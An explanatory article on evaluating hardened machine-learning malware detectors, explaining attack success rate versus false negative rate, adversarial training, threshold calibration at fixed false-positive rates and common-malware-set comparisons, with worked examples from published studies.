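# Measuring how much hardening improves a malware detector: attack success rate and false negative rate before and after

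## Malware detectors, evasion attacks and hardening

Malware is software written to do harm, and a malware detector is a program that decides whether a file is malware or benign. Older detectors compare the file with signatures taken from known malware. As Ling, Wu and colleagues point out in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024), that method cannot catch malware nobody has catalogued yet, and over the past two decades researchers and antivirus companies have added machine learning. A model trains on a large collection of files labelled "malware" or "benign", and the patterns it learns often hold for new files.

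An attacker can evade a machine-learning detector by altering a piece of malware, while keeping its harmful function, until the model scores it like an ordinary program. Hardening is any change to a detector meant to make this more difficult. It is usually adversarial training, in which developers train the model on malware that was altered to evade it but is still labeled "malware". Measuring how much this improved a detector requires knowing how the detector classifies programs and how testers count its errors.

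### A score and a threshold

A learned detector gives each file a score, which rises with the file's resemblance to the malware in the training data. The detector classifies files that score at or above a threshold as malware and the rest as benign. In MalConv, a neural network for Windows programs that several later studies attack or use as a baseline, the score is a probability and the threshold is 0.5, according to *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018).

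A detector's threshold doesn't have to be 0.5. An operator who gets too many false alarms can raise it without changing the model. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, run each detector on benign files and set its threshold at the score that only 0.5%, 1% or 2% of those files reach. A threshold specified by its false alarm rate is called an operating point.

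The model needs numbers as input, and studies of hardening mostly use one of two kinds. For Windows programs, the input is often the file's raw bytes, each an integer from 0 to 255, so nobody has to decide beforehand what a suspicious program looks like. Raff, Barker and colleagues introduced this approach in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (2017) with MalConv, which processes sequences of more than two million steps. According to *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018), the network reads up to 2 megabytes, pads shorter files, cuts off longer ones and scans the result in windows of 500 bytes.

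Android malware detectors usually take as input a long list of yes/no features, such as whether the app requests permission to send text messages or whether its code calls the function that returns the phone's device number. Each feature has the value 1 for yes and 0 for no. The standard list comes from Drebin, an early Android detector. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) sorts the Drebin features into eight groups. Four come from the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components, and four come from the code, including calls to the operating system (API calls) and network addresses. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) starts from 1.5 million Drebin features and keeps the 10,000 most distinctive. It also tests a list called RAMDA, which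 has 379 features.

Drebin gives every feature a weight and scores an app by adding the weights of the features present, plus a constant, according to *Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection* (2018). In an invented example, the text-message permission has a weight of 1.2, the device-number call has a weight of 0.7, the constant is −1.0 and the threshold is 0. An app with both features scores 0.9, so Drebin classifies it as malware. An app with only the device-number call scores −0.3, so Drebin classifies it as benign.

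### Counting the outcomes

A test on labelled files has four possible outcomes, because a file is either malware or benign and the verdict is either right or wrong. Eljamal and Hendawi (2026), in *Bytes to Threats*, report all four for MalwareFormer, a detector that reads the first 50,000 bytes of a Windows program:

| | Verdict: malware | Verdict: benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 16,966 | 245 | 17,211 |
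| Benign files | 253 | 12,769 | 13,022 |

Three rates follow from the table. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of malware that the detector catches, 16,966 / 17,211 = 98.58%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share that it misses, 245 / 17,211 = 1.42%. The TPR and FNR always add up to 100%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign files that the detector flags as malware, 253 / 13,022 = 1.94%.

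Each rate is calculated within one row, so none of them depends directly on the proportion of malware in the test set, but accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, does. In MalwareFormer's results, for example, accuracy is 99.06% on 5,011 files whose bytes look close to random, usually because they have been compressed or encrypted. That is slightly higher than on the whole test set, yet the FPR on the same files is 14.24%. Accuracy stays high because nearly all of these files are malware. The published rates imply that only about 300 are benign, too few for their errors to lower accuracy much.

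The proportion of malware also affects how many errors of each kind a detector makes in use. More than half of this test set is malware, whereas Bostani and colleagues keep malware at about 10% of their Android collections to be realistic. In 10,000 files with 10% malware, MalwareFormer's rates would give about 14 missed pieces of malware and 175 false alarms.

Lowering the threshold makes the detector label more files as malware, both malicious and benign, so the FNR falls and the FPR rises. A detector that flags every file has an FNR of zero, so a detection rate (TPR) should be reported with the FPR. For example, *Android HIV* (2018) reports that Drebin had a TPR of 94% at an FPR of 1% on apps collected between 2010 and 2012.

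### Evasion attacks

The FNR discussed so far is the clean FNR, measured on malware as its makers released it. In an evasion attack, someone alters malware that the detector would catch to make the detector classify it as benign. An altered file that succeeds is called an adversarial sample. The attack happens after training and doesn't change the model or the threshold. Each success moves one file from the "caught" cell to the "missed" cell in the malware row of the count table and leaves the benign row unchanged. The attack success rate is roughly the share of attacked files that move from "caught" to "missed".

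Attacks can edit either a program or the features extracted from it. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this distinction. A feature mapping φ converts a program z into the list of numbers x = φ(z) that the model takes as input. A feature-space attack works on x directly, searching for a change δ such that the model classifies x + δ as benign. A problem-space attack transforms z itself, and the detector then extracts features from the modified program.

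In the invented example above, suppose that a feature common in harmless apps has a weight of −1.1. Changing its value from 0 to 1 lowers the malicious app's score from 0.9 to −0.2, below the threshold. This completes the attack in feature space, but the attacker still needs an app with those features. The mapping φ cannot simply be inverted to produce one, because many programs can share one feature list and some feature lists belong to no program. On Android, according to *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026), turning a 0 into a 1 requires adding the corresponding code or permission, while turning a 1 into a 0 may mean removing something the malware needs to function. Code added for one feature also tends to introduce others, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features, and these can raise the score again.

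A feature-space attack can therefore succeed against the model without producing any working malware. Researchers still use these attacks, largely because they are fast. Bostani and colleagues report that their feature-space attacks took between 0.002 and 0.09 seconds per sample, while the problem-space attacks they studied usually took more than 200 seconds.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's internals, including its parameters and its gradients, which show how a small change in each input affects the score. A black-box attacker can only submit files and see the output. Li and colleagues let their black-box attacker see the score, so the attacker can tell whether a change helped even when the attempt fails, while McFadden and colleagues reveal only the verdict. Ling and colleagues assume that a black-box attacker still knows what type of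 features the detector uses.

Studies of hardening repeatedly use five attacks. The first two in this list are white-box attacks in feature space, and the other three edit real programs.

- PGD (projected gradient descent) takes repeated small steps on the features in the direction that most increases the model's error, and after each step pulls the result back inside a fixed limit.
- JSMA (the Jacobian-based saliency map attack) uses the gradients to find the most influential features and changes those.
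- PK-Greedy, which Pierazzi and colleagues devised, transplants code from benign Android apps into malicious ones and picks the code with full knowledge of the model (PK stands for "perfect knowledge").
- EvadeDroid also transplants benign code into Android malware, but has only the detector's verdicts to go by.
- MalGuise, the attack of Ling and colleagues, searches over edits to a Windows program's control flow, the routes that execution can take through its instructions, and needs only black-box access.

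### Adversarial training

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated attack and defence as two halves of a single optimisation problem. In a form close to the one that McFadden and colleagues use for malware, it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\max_{x'\in\Delta(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y\big)\right]$$

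The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. Here x is the feature list of a training file and y is its correct label. Δ(x) is the set of altered versions that the developers allow for, such as every version that differs from x in at most five features, and x′ is one member of that set. The model is f, and θ is its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss L is small when the model's score fits the label and large when it does not. The inner "max" picks the altered version with the largest loss. The 𝔼 averages that worst-case loss over the training data D, and the outer "min" adjusts θ to reduce the average.

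Suppose a malware sample scores 0.9 unaltered, and two permitted alterations of it score 0.6 and 0.2. With logarithmic loss, −ln(score), the three losses are 0.11, 0.51 and 1.61. Ordinary training tries to reduce the loss of 0.11 on the unaltered file, which the model already handles well, while adversarial training tries to reduce the largest loss, 1.61. Developers normally alter only malware, since an attacker has little to gain from getting a harmless file flagged, and they may alter only some of the malware samples. Bostani and colleagues try shares from 10% to 100%.

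Developers cannot compute the formula's "max" exactly for a neural network. With 10,000 yes/no features and exactly five changes, one app has more than 800 quadrillion altered versions, too many to score in practice. Developers instead use an attack such as PGD, which quickly finds a damaging version but doesn't guarantee that it is the worst. The alterations the model learns to resist therefore depend on which attack the developers used and how they defined Δ(x). The formula provides no guarantee against alterations outside Δ(x).

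Adversarial retraining is a simpler procedure that is often also called adversarial training. Developers run an attack once, usually against the undefended detector, add the resulting adversarial samples to the training data, and train again. In adversarial training proper, they rerun the attack during training, against the model's current parameters. Once a retrained detector has learned to catch a fixed set of samples, those samples have little further effect on the model, though new alterations might still evade it. Bostani and colleagues list retraining among the reasons why earlier work on malware is so little help in judging what adversarial training can do.

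Researchers who prepare adversarial samples before training, instead of recomputing them at every step, usually do so to save time. Li and colleagues harden a Windows detector both ways, recomputing PGD changes in every training step but preparing MalGuise samples in advance against the undefended detector. In their slowest setup, attacking the older part of the training malware took 17.66 hours with 30 parallel workers, while training the model took 0.22 hours. On Android, Bostani and colleagues cut the time per problem-space sample to about one second by precomputing how each code transplant changes the features, but a single pass through the training data with PK-Greedy could still take about 15 hours.

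Either procedure leaves the developers with two detectors, one undefended and one hardened, which have different parameters and so give different scores to the same files. A hardened detector can still be evaded. Pierazzi and colleagues evaded both Drebin and Sec-SVM, a version of Drebin that other researchers had built to withstand evasion. Anyone deciding whether to replace the undefended detector with the hardened one needs to know how much better the hardened one is, and against which attacks.

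## What attack success rate and false negative rate each count

The attack success rate (ASR) and the false negative rate (FNR) both rise when more malware gets past a detector, but they have different denominators. The ASR is the share of attacked malware, all of it detected before the attack, that evades detection afterwards. The FNR is the share of all malware, altered or not, that the detector misses. A hardened detector can therefore have a lower ASR than the original but miss more malware overall.

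### The two denominators

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 malware samples. Before any attack, the detector catches 900 and misses 100, so its clean FNR is 10%. An attacker then alters all 900 detected samples, and 540 of them evade detection, so the ASR is 540 / 900 = 60%. The detector now misses those 540 plus the original 100, so its FNR under attack is 640 / 1,000 = 64%.

El Maouaki, Izen and colleagues (2026), in *Q-MALDetect*, a study of a detector for Linux programs, write the ASR as a formula:

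$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\#\{i : f(x_i)=1,\; f(x_i^{\text{adv}})=0\}}{\#\{i : f(x_i)=1\}}$$

Here $x_i$ is a malware sample, $x_i^{\text{adv}}$ is its altered version, and $f$ is the detector's verdict, 1 for malware and 0 for benign. The denominator counts the samples that the detector caught before the attack, and the numerator counts how many of those it missed after they were altered. Both exclude malware that the detector missed before the attack, because those ordinary mistakes would otherwise count as successes for the attacker. *PhantomCall* (2026), which presents an attack on Windows detectors and others that works through a program's function calls, also starts from detected malware and calls ASR the most commonly used metric for such attacks.

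The ASR counts only malware that the detector caught before the attack, so it measures the attack's effect well but is a poor guide to how much malware the detector catches. A detector that catches one malware sample in 1,000, and still catches it after the attack, has an ASR of 0% and an FNR of 99.9%.

### From one rate to the other

A simple formula connects the two rates. With N malware samples, the detector misses FNR × N of them before the attack and catches (1 − FNR) × N. The attack turns a share of the caught samples, equal to the ASR, into misses. Adding the old misses to the new ones and dividing by N gives:

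$$\text{FNR}_{\text{attack}} = \text{FNR}_{\text{clean}} + (1-\text{FNR}_{\text{clean}})\times \text{ASR}$$

In the example, the false negative rate under attack is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.64. Equivalently, the true positive rate (TPR) under attack is the clean TPR times (1 − ASR), or 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36.

The clean FNR and the ASR can be combined only if they come from the same detector, at the same threshold, on the same malware. El Maouaki and colleagues report that their undefended detector catches 99.6% of malware, but they measured this on its training files and the ASR on 100 samples kept out of training. Detectors usually do better on their training files, so the resulting clean FNR of 0.4% is probably too low to combine with that ASR.

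The formula also applies only if attackers alter every detected sample. If they alter only a random share q of them, the last term becomes (1 − FNR) × q × ASR. With q at 10%, the FNR under attack in the example is 15.4% instead of 64%. A detector's clean FNR therefore matters much more than its ASR if few attackers target it.

Finally, malware that the detector missed before the attack must still be missed afterward. An attacker who knows that a file already evades detection has no reason to change it, but an attacker may not know, and testers sometimes alter every file they have. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) ran five attack tools on a large collection of Windows malware, kept at most one altered version of each file, and scored the results with EMBER, a widely used detector built from decision trees.

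In the part of the collection sorted by malware family, EMBER detected 18,750 of the 44,607 original files, about 42%. Altered versions of 18,441 of these evaded it, for an ASR of 98.4%. The formula predicts an FNR under attack of about 99.3%, but EMBER missed 92.5% of the 44,347 altered files. The gap comes from 3,001 files that EMBER originally missed but caught after a tool altered them. Pesidious, a tool aimed at a different detector, produced all but one of these.

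In the part of the collection sorted by malware type, only 218 files went from missed to caught, and the formula gives about 94%, close to the actual 93.5%. So the formula is a reasonable approximation when attackers aim at the detector under test, but it can overstate the damage when they aim at something else.

### A lower ASR with more missed malware

The April 2026 study by Li and colleagues shows how far the ASR and the FNR can diverge. They hardened AdvDA, a Windows malware detector that its developers update regularly because malware changes over time. AdvDA turns each program into an image and classifies it with a neural network originally trained on photographs. It learns from a fixed set of older malware, in this study from March to May 2024, and from 500 recent files, some malware and some benign. Li and colleagues updated it with files from one month and tested it on malware from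 the next, for five test months from August to December 2024. In each month of the data after the first, between 27% and 50% of the malware families had not appeared in the month before.

The comparison covers nine configurations. One is the undefended AdvDA. Six use adversarial training with PGD, the white-box attack that edits the model's input. These six combine three training recipes with either a small or a large limit on the size of the change. The other two train on the output of MalGuise, the black-box attack that edits a program's control flow. MalGuise (clean) trains on altered versions of the recent malware but leaves the older malware unchanged, while MalGuise (adv) trains on altered versions of both.

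The clean TPR and the ASR against MalGuise in the table below come from the study's summary of results. The study does not report the FNRs under attack, which are calculated by putting its averages into the formula.

| Configuration | Clean TPR | Clean FNR | ASR, MalGuise | FNR under attack (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 70.3% | 29.7% | 12.9% | about 39% |
| MalGuise (clean) | 70.0% | 30.0% | 5.1% | about 34% |
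| MalGuise (adv) | 31.3% | 68.7% | 3.2% | about 70% |

MalGuise (adv) has the lowest ASR but misses the most malware, about twice as much as MalGuise (clean). It misses 68.7% of unaltered malware, and the attack adds only about one percentage point. Li and colleagues think that training on altered versions of older malware taught the model patterns found neither in ordinary malware nor in the recent files it has to classify. They recommend MalGuise (clean) after considering both ASR and clean TPR.

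A developer can also use the formula to work out how much clean detection is worth giving up for a lower ASR. The undefended detector catches 70.3% × (1 − 0.129), or about 61%, of the malware when every detected sample is attacked. A hardened detector with an ASR of 3.2% needs a clean TPR of about 63% to catch the same share, but MalGuise (adv) has a clean TPR of half that.

These FNRs are approximate for two reasons. First, the ASR covers only malware that all nine detectors caught before the attack, while the TPR covers all the malware in the test month. Malware that every detector catches tends to score well above the threshold, so attackers would probably succeed more often with the other malware. The true FNRs under attack are therefore likely to be higher than the table shows.

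Both rates are also averages over five months and three operating points, and multiplying two averages does not generally give the average of the products. Suppose a detector has a TPR of 50% and an ASR of 20% at one threshold, and a TPR of 90% and an ASR of 4% at another. The correct average FNR under attack is 36.8%, but calculating it from the average TPR and average ASR gives 38.4%.

Neither problem puts the main result in doubt. MalGuise (clean) would miss as much malware as MalGuise (adv) only if its ASR over all the malware it detects reached about 57%, and its measured ASR is 5.1%. The five-point gap between MalGuise (clean) and the undefended detector is less certain, because the undefended detector's ASR had a standard deviation of 8.8 points across the test months. The gap also shrinks if attackers alter only some of the malware. If they altered a tenth of it, both detectors would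 miss between 30% and 31%.

Smaller differences in ASR can disappear in the FNR under attack. Two of the PGD recipes, DART (adv) and DART (kl), differ in how they alter the older training files. When Li and colleagues trained and attacked both with the larger limit, DART (adv) had an ASR of 12.1% and a clean TPR of 57.5%, while DART (kl) had an ASR of 15.6% and a clean TPR of 60.1%. DART (kl)'s higher clean TPR offsets its higher ASR, so the formula gives both an FNR under attack of about 49%.

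The FNR under attack doesn't separate the attacker's successes from the detector's ordinary mistakes. A detector with a clean FNR of 5% and an ASR of 37% misses about 40% of malware under attack, and so does one with a clean FNR of 38% and an ASR of 3.5%. The first detector would benefit from hardening, but hardening the second would achieve almost nothing, because it would miss most of that malware even without an attack.

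### Different rates called "attack success"

Authors do not all use the same denominator, and some use other names, such as "evasion rate". In the example with 1,000 malware samples, suppose the attack had no way to alter 90 of the 900 detected samples. The same test then yields four different figures:

| Counted as successes | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 540 samples that went from caught to missed | 900 samples caught before the attack | 60% |
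| The same 540 | 810 caught samples that the attack could alter | 67% |
| The same 540 | All 1,000 malware samples | 54% |
| The 540 and the 100 missed from the start | All 1,000 malware samples | 64% |

Wheeler, Aryal and Gupta (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors using Control Flow Graphs*, test an attack on a detector that reads the sequence of function names in a Windows program. The attack calculates how much each name contributes to a "malware" verdict and replaces the names that contribute to it. In some malware, no name on its own pushes the detector toward that verdict, so the attack has nothing to replace and stops. Wheeler and colleagues call these samples unimprovable and report one rate that includes them and another that excludes them.

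Each trial used 2,500 malware samples, and the success rates are averages over three trials. With one round of replacements, the attack succeeded on 87.72% of all samples against a detector trained on the smaller dataset. Excluding the unimprovable samples left about 2,255 and raised the success rate to 97.24%. Against a detector trained on a much larger dataset, the two rates were 61.51% and 85.40%. The gap between the rates grew from about 10 points to 24 because more than a quarter of the samples were unimprovable against the second detector.

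The two rates can move in opposite directions. On the smaller dataset, allowing a second round raised the average success rate over all attempts from 87.72% to 88.52%, but lowered the rate excluding unimprovable samples from 97.24% to 93.81%. Wheeler and colleagues suspect that an outlier among the three trials caused the drop. Even so, someone who saw only one of these rates would misjudge how the other changed.

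The rate over all attempts is the safer choice for judging hardening. Suppose an attack can alter 900 of 1,000 detected samples before hardening and succeeds on 810. After hardening, it can alter only 300 and succeeds on 270. The rate over all attempts falls from 81% to 27%, but the rate over alterable samples stays at 90% and doesn't reflect the improvement.

El Maouaki and colleagues face a similar choice with attacks that insert harmless instructions into a program. These attacks sometimes find no safe place to insert the instructions, or produce an invalid file. The reported ASR covers only the files that the attack rebuilt successfully. To get the ASR over all initially detected malware, they explain, one multiplies the reported figure by the share of those files that the attack could rebuild. If that share were 80%, for example, the 32.9% they report for one of the attacks would become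 about 26%.

After adversarial training, the reported rate for that attack was 9.0%. The fall from 32.9% to 9.0% accurately reflects the change for all detected malware only if the attack could rebuild the same share of files both times. That isn't guaranteed, because the attack uses the detector to choose where to insert the instructions, and hardening the detector may change those locations.

The opposite problem arises when authors count the detector's ordinary mistakes as attack successes. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (Alevcan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) defines the ASR as the share of all test examples that the detector gets wrong after the attack. Its detector is 88.2% accurate on unaltered files, so by this definition an attack that changed nothing would have a success rate of 11.8%.

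Counting files that the detector already misclassified before the attack inflates ASR most when the attack is weak. With the smallest change they tested, Alevcan and colleagues report an ASR of 18.9% for FGSM, a one-step relative of PGD, and 16.0% for PGD. If the files misclassified before the attack stayed misclassified, the ASR over the remaining files would be only about 8.0% for FGSM and 4.8% for PGD. Most of the reported ASR would then come from errors the detector makes without any attack, and FGSM's rate would be about 1.7 times PGD's instead of 1.2 times.

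Defining ASR to include errors the detector makes without an attack can also make hardening look worse at resisting attacks than it is. If adversarial training lowered a detector's clean accuracy from 88% to 80%, its ASR would start at 20% instead of 12% before the attacker did anything. The lost accuracy is a real drawback of the hardening, but it belongs in the clean FNR and the false positive rate, which show which kind of mistake the detector is making.

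Other studies divide by all the malware in the test set, as *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) does for its "untargeted evasion rate". If the evaded samples include malware that the detector missed from the start, this rate is the FNR under attack. Definitions of success also vary. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) counts an attack as successful overall only if the sample also escapes a second system that picks out unusual files for review.

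A study that publishes the underlying counts avoids most of these difficulties. Readers can calculate every rate in the table above from the number of malware samples, the number caught before the attack, the number attacked, the number that evaded detection, and the number missed before the attack but detected after it.

### Why accuracy and F1 can stay high

Many studies summarise a detector's performance with accuracy or with the F1 score. F1 combines recall, which is another name for the TPR, with precision, the share of files flagged as malware that really are malware:

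$$F_1 = \frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

A high F1 on ordinary files does not show how well a detector catches altered ones. Košťál and Jureček demonstrated this by deliberately damaging a detector's training data. Their original detector, trained on malware sorted by family, had an F1 of 0.996 and missed 26.1% of the adversarial test samples. They then retrained it with adversarial samples mislabeled as benign, which made up only 0.5% of the training data. The retrained detector still had an F1 of 0.996 but missed 92.8% of the adversarial test samples.

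The F1 did not change because Košťál and Jureček calculated it on the original test set, which contains no altered malware. The retrained detector had learned to classify altered malware as harmless, but it still detected ordinary malware. F1 is calculated only from precision and recall, and both were therefore almost unchanged on ordinary files.

Hardening the detector by adding the samples with their correct label, "malware", generally reduced the share of adversarial samples that evaded detection to below the original 26.1%. The F1 stayed between 0.995 and 0.997, so someone choosing a detector by F1 could not have told the hardened one from the one ruined by mislabelled data.

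Adding altered malware to the test set helps, but the result depends on how much is added. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček et al., 2026) tests detectors on a mixture of benign files, unaltered malware and altered copies of the same malware. For the Mokes malware family, the undefended detector classified every unaltered file correctly, but 95.83% of the attacks on it succeeded. On the mixture, its accuracy was 0.68 and its recall was 0.51.

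The detector has lost nearly all ability to detect altered malware, but those figures make it look only mediocre. If the three kinds of file are equally common, and the detector correctly classifies all the benign files, all the unaltered malware and about 4% of the altered malware, its accuracy is (1 + 1 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.68. Recall is near one half because half of the malware in the mixture is unaltered.

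Accuracy can stay high even when every malware sample in the test set is attacked, because benign files usually outnumber malware. Suppose the test set contains the 1,000 malware samples from the earlier example and 9,000 benign files, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the benign files. The attack raises the FNR from 10% to 64%, but accuracy falls only from 98.1% to 92.7%, which many people would still consider good. F1 does reflect the damage once the test set contains the attacked malware, falling from 0.90 to 0.50.

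## The same false alarm rate and the same malware before and after

A detector that flags every file as malware has an FNR of zero and an ASR of zero, because no alteration can get a file past it. It would also block every harmless program, so nobody could use it. Hardening can have a milder form of this effect, making a detector more likely to flag any file. Its FNR and ASR then fall, but the undefended detector's would probably fall too if its operator lowered the threshold. A fair comparison therefore requires setting both detectors to the same FPR and starting the attacks from the same malware samples.

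### Setting both thresholds

Hardening changes the scores that a detector gives to benign files as well as to malware, so the same threshold of 0.5 might give an FPR of 1% before hardening and 4% after. The FPR is natural to hold fixed because it determines how many false alarms people have to deal with. *Transferable Cost-Aware Security Policy Implementation for Malware Detection Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that organisations typically choose an FPR low enough for their experts to examine every alert. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020) gives 0.1% as an example of a target FPR that developers build a model to meet.

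For a target FPR of 1%, the procedure is as follows:

1. Set aside benign files that neither detector trained on, and divide them into a calibration set and a test set.
2. Score the calibration set with the undefended detector and sort the scores from highest to lowest. If there are 10,000 files, the 100th-highest score becomes the threshold. Suppose it is 0.62.
3. Score the same files with the hardened detector. Its 100th-highest score might be 0.81, which becomes its own threshold.
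4. Count how many files in the benign test set each detector flags, and report these FPRs.
5. Measure the clean FNR and run the attack without changing either threshold again.

According to *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021), earlier studies almost always picked the threshold on the test set instead of a separate calibration set, and reported the TPR at that threshold. This guarantees the desired FPR on the test files but doesn't show whether the detector would achieve it on new ones.

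The attack has to come last because its result depends on the threshold. Suppose ten altered samples score 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. Six of them evade detection at a threshold of 0.65, but only three do at 0.35, so the ASR halves without any change to the model. Testers also can't always reuse samples made for one threshold at a different one. MalGuise, for example, stops as soon as a file's score drops below the threshold, so many of its samples would fail at a slightly lower threshold even if a longer search would have succeeded.

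Two detectors with the same FPR may raise false alarms on different files, and some false alarms do more harm than others. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* describes 58 benign files whose complex macros resemble malicious ones. Most came from two financial tools that many businesses use. Their scores ranged from near 0% to near 100%, so a threshold high enough to remove all these false alarms would have labeled almost every file benign. If hardening creates a group of false alarms like this, the overall FPR may not reveal it.

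### How many benign files the FPR requires

At a target FPR of 0.1%, a calibration set of 1,000 benign files would leave the threshold to a single file. The number of benign files needed to estimate an FPR of p to within a fraction α of its value, with 95% confidence, is about:

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\,(1-p)}{\alpha^2\,p}$$

Estimating an FPR of 1% to within half of its true value (α = 0.5) takes about 1,500 benign files, and estimating an FPR of 0.1% that closely takes about 15,000. In both cases, the expected number of false alarms is about 15. Estimating the FPR to within a tenth of its true value takes about 38,000 files at 1% and 384,000 at 0.1%.

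*Improving Zero-Day Malware Testing Methodology Using Statistically Significant Time-Lagged Test Samples* (2016) recommends about a million benign files to measure FPRs between 0.001% and 0.1%, with the same tolerance of one half. Most of those files are needed for the lower end of the range. The paper recommends only about 10,000 malware samples to estimate the TPR to within 1% of its value, because detections are much more common than false alarms.

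Few studies of hardening have that many benign files. Li and colleagues collected 16,000 and assigned half to the older part of their data, where they set the thresholds. If they kept a quarter of that half for testing, as they did with the older malware, they had about 2,000 files for calibration. The threshold for an FPR of 0.5% would then depend on the ten highest scores, and the true FPR could easily be between 0.25% and 0.85%. They used the same calibration files for all nine detectors, which helps because an unusual batch would affect every threshold.

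Calibrating two detectors on different numbers of files can give them very different false positive rates. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), a study of systems that look for intrusions in records of computer activity, examines what happens when the threshold is set at the highest benign score in the calibration data. With N files, the expected false positive rate is then 1/(N + 1), or 1% for 99 files and 0.1% for 999. Using only part of one system's calibration data raised its median number of false positives from 2 to 464, although the model and its test scores stayed the same.

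### Fewer misses and more false alarms

*Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) compares a plain neural network that detects Android malware with seven defended versions. Among these, AT-rFGSM uses adversarial training with one attack, and AT-MaxMA uses it with a mixture of attacks. ICNN adds a second detector that looks for altered files. PAD-SMA also adds one and trains both detectors adversarially.

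The second detector sometimes finds a file suspicious that the first considers benign. In "conservative" mode, the system then labels the file as malware. In "deferred" mode, it sets the file aside for further analysis, and the error rates leave that file out. Some of the results without any attack were:

| Detector | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 2.13% | 3.13% |
| AT-rFGSM | 1.13% | 6.45% |
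| AT-MaxMA | 0.77% | 9.61% |
| ICNN, conservative | 2.00% | 10.63% |
| PAD-SMA, deferred | 0.86% | 7.86% |
| PAD-SMA, conservative | 0.81% | 10.43% |

PAD-SMA in conservative mode misses well under half as much malware as the plain network, but it flags more than three times as many benign files. In a set of 10,000 files, 1,000 of them malicious, it would catch about 13 more malicious files than the plain network and raise about 657 more false alarms, which is about 50 for each extra detection.

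This doesn't show that PAD-SMA is better at telling malware from benign files, because lowering the plain network's threshold would also lower its FNR. A fair comparison needs the plain network's FNR at an FPR of 10.43%, or PAD-SMA's at 3.13%. The published rates include neither, so they don't show that PAD-SMA is worse either.

A crude check is to compare these detectors with random relabelling. If 7.5% of the files that the plain network calls benign were relabelled as malware at random, the FPR would rise to 10.43% and the FNR would fall to 1.97%. PAD-SMA's FNR of 0.81% is clearly better, so its extra alarms aren't random. ICNN's FNR of 2.00%, at a slightly higher FPR, is no better than random relabelling. But random relabelling is a weak baseline, because lowering the plain network's threshold would flag the most suspicious of the remaining files first.

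Calibration is unnecessary only when one detector is at least as good as the other on both rates. AT-MaxMA has a lower FNR and a lower FPR than PAD-SMA in conservative mode, although the difference in FNR is only one of the 3,104 malware samples in the test.

A detector with two parts has two thresholds. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi set the second detector's threshold so that it flagged the most suspicious 5% of ordinary validation files. In conservative mode, the benign files among them become false alarms, so some of the high FPR comes from this setting. A fair test would adjust the thresholds until the whole system matched the plain network's FPR. For deferred mode, it would also have to report the share of files set aside, which was 4.56% for PAD-SMA, because a detector can lower its measured error rates by leaving difficult files unclassified.

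Adversarial training produced the same pattern years earlier. Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues trained networks to detect Windows malware from which of 22,761 system functions a program calls, in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018). The undefended network had an FPR of 8.2% and an FNR of 8.1%. The network that resisted attacks best had an FPR 3.6 percentage points higher and an FNR 2.4 points lower. Al-Dujaili and colleagues suggest that altered malware looks more like benign software, so a model that learns to flag it also flags more benign software.

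Comparing only FNRs can also make hardening look worse than it is. Another of their networks, hardened with adversarial samples made by a different method, had an FPR 3.9 points lower than the undefended network and an FNR 5.9 points higher. At least part of that rise in FNR came from a stricter standard for calling a file malware.

### The common malware set

Even at the same FPR, two detectors catch different malware, so their ASRs describe different groups of samples.

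Suppose a test has 1,000 malware samples. The undefended detector catches 900, of which 700 score far above its threshold and 200 only just exceed it. An attack succeeds on 20% of the first group and 80% of the second, which makes 300 successes and an ASR of 33%. The hardened detector catches only the 700 high-scoring samples, and the attack still succeeds on 20% of them, so its ASR is 20%. The ASR falls even though no sample has become harder to disguise, because the hardened detector no longer catches the 200 that were easiest to disguise. The FNR under attack rises from 40% to 44%.

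Li and colleagues avoid this by attacking only a "common malware set". For each test month and FPR, this set contains the malware that all nine detectors score above their own thresholds. Each detector's ASR is the number of these samples that evade it after the attack, divided by the size of the set. In the example, the common set is the 700 clear cases, and the ASR is 20% for both detectors. Taking the same number of samples for each detector, such as 1,000 random true positives, would not have the same effect unless the samples themselves were the same.

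The common set has a price, which Li and colleagues partly acknowledge. It can't be larger than the set caught by the weakest detector, and it contains only malware that every detector recognises fairly easily. The sets in their study were small:

| Test month (2024) | 0.5% FPR | 1% FPR | 2% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 97 | 270 | 453 |
| September | 54 | 188 | 317 |
| October | 85 | 332 | 482 |
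| November | 257 | 331 | 541 |
| December | 130 | 224 | 359 |

On average, these sets contain about a fifth of the malware collected in those months, mainly because the weakest detector, MalGuise (adv), catches so little. The smallest set has only 54 samples, so one sample changes its ASR by almost two percentage points. A plain average over all 15 sets also gives this set as much weight as the largest, which has 541 samples.

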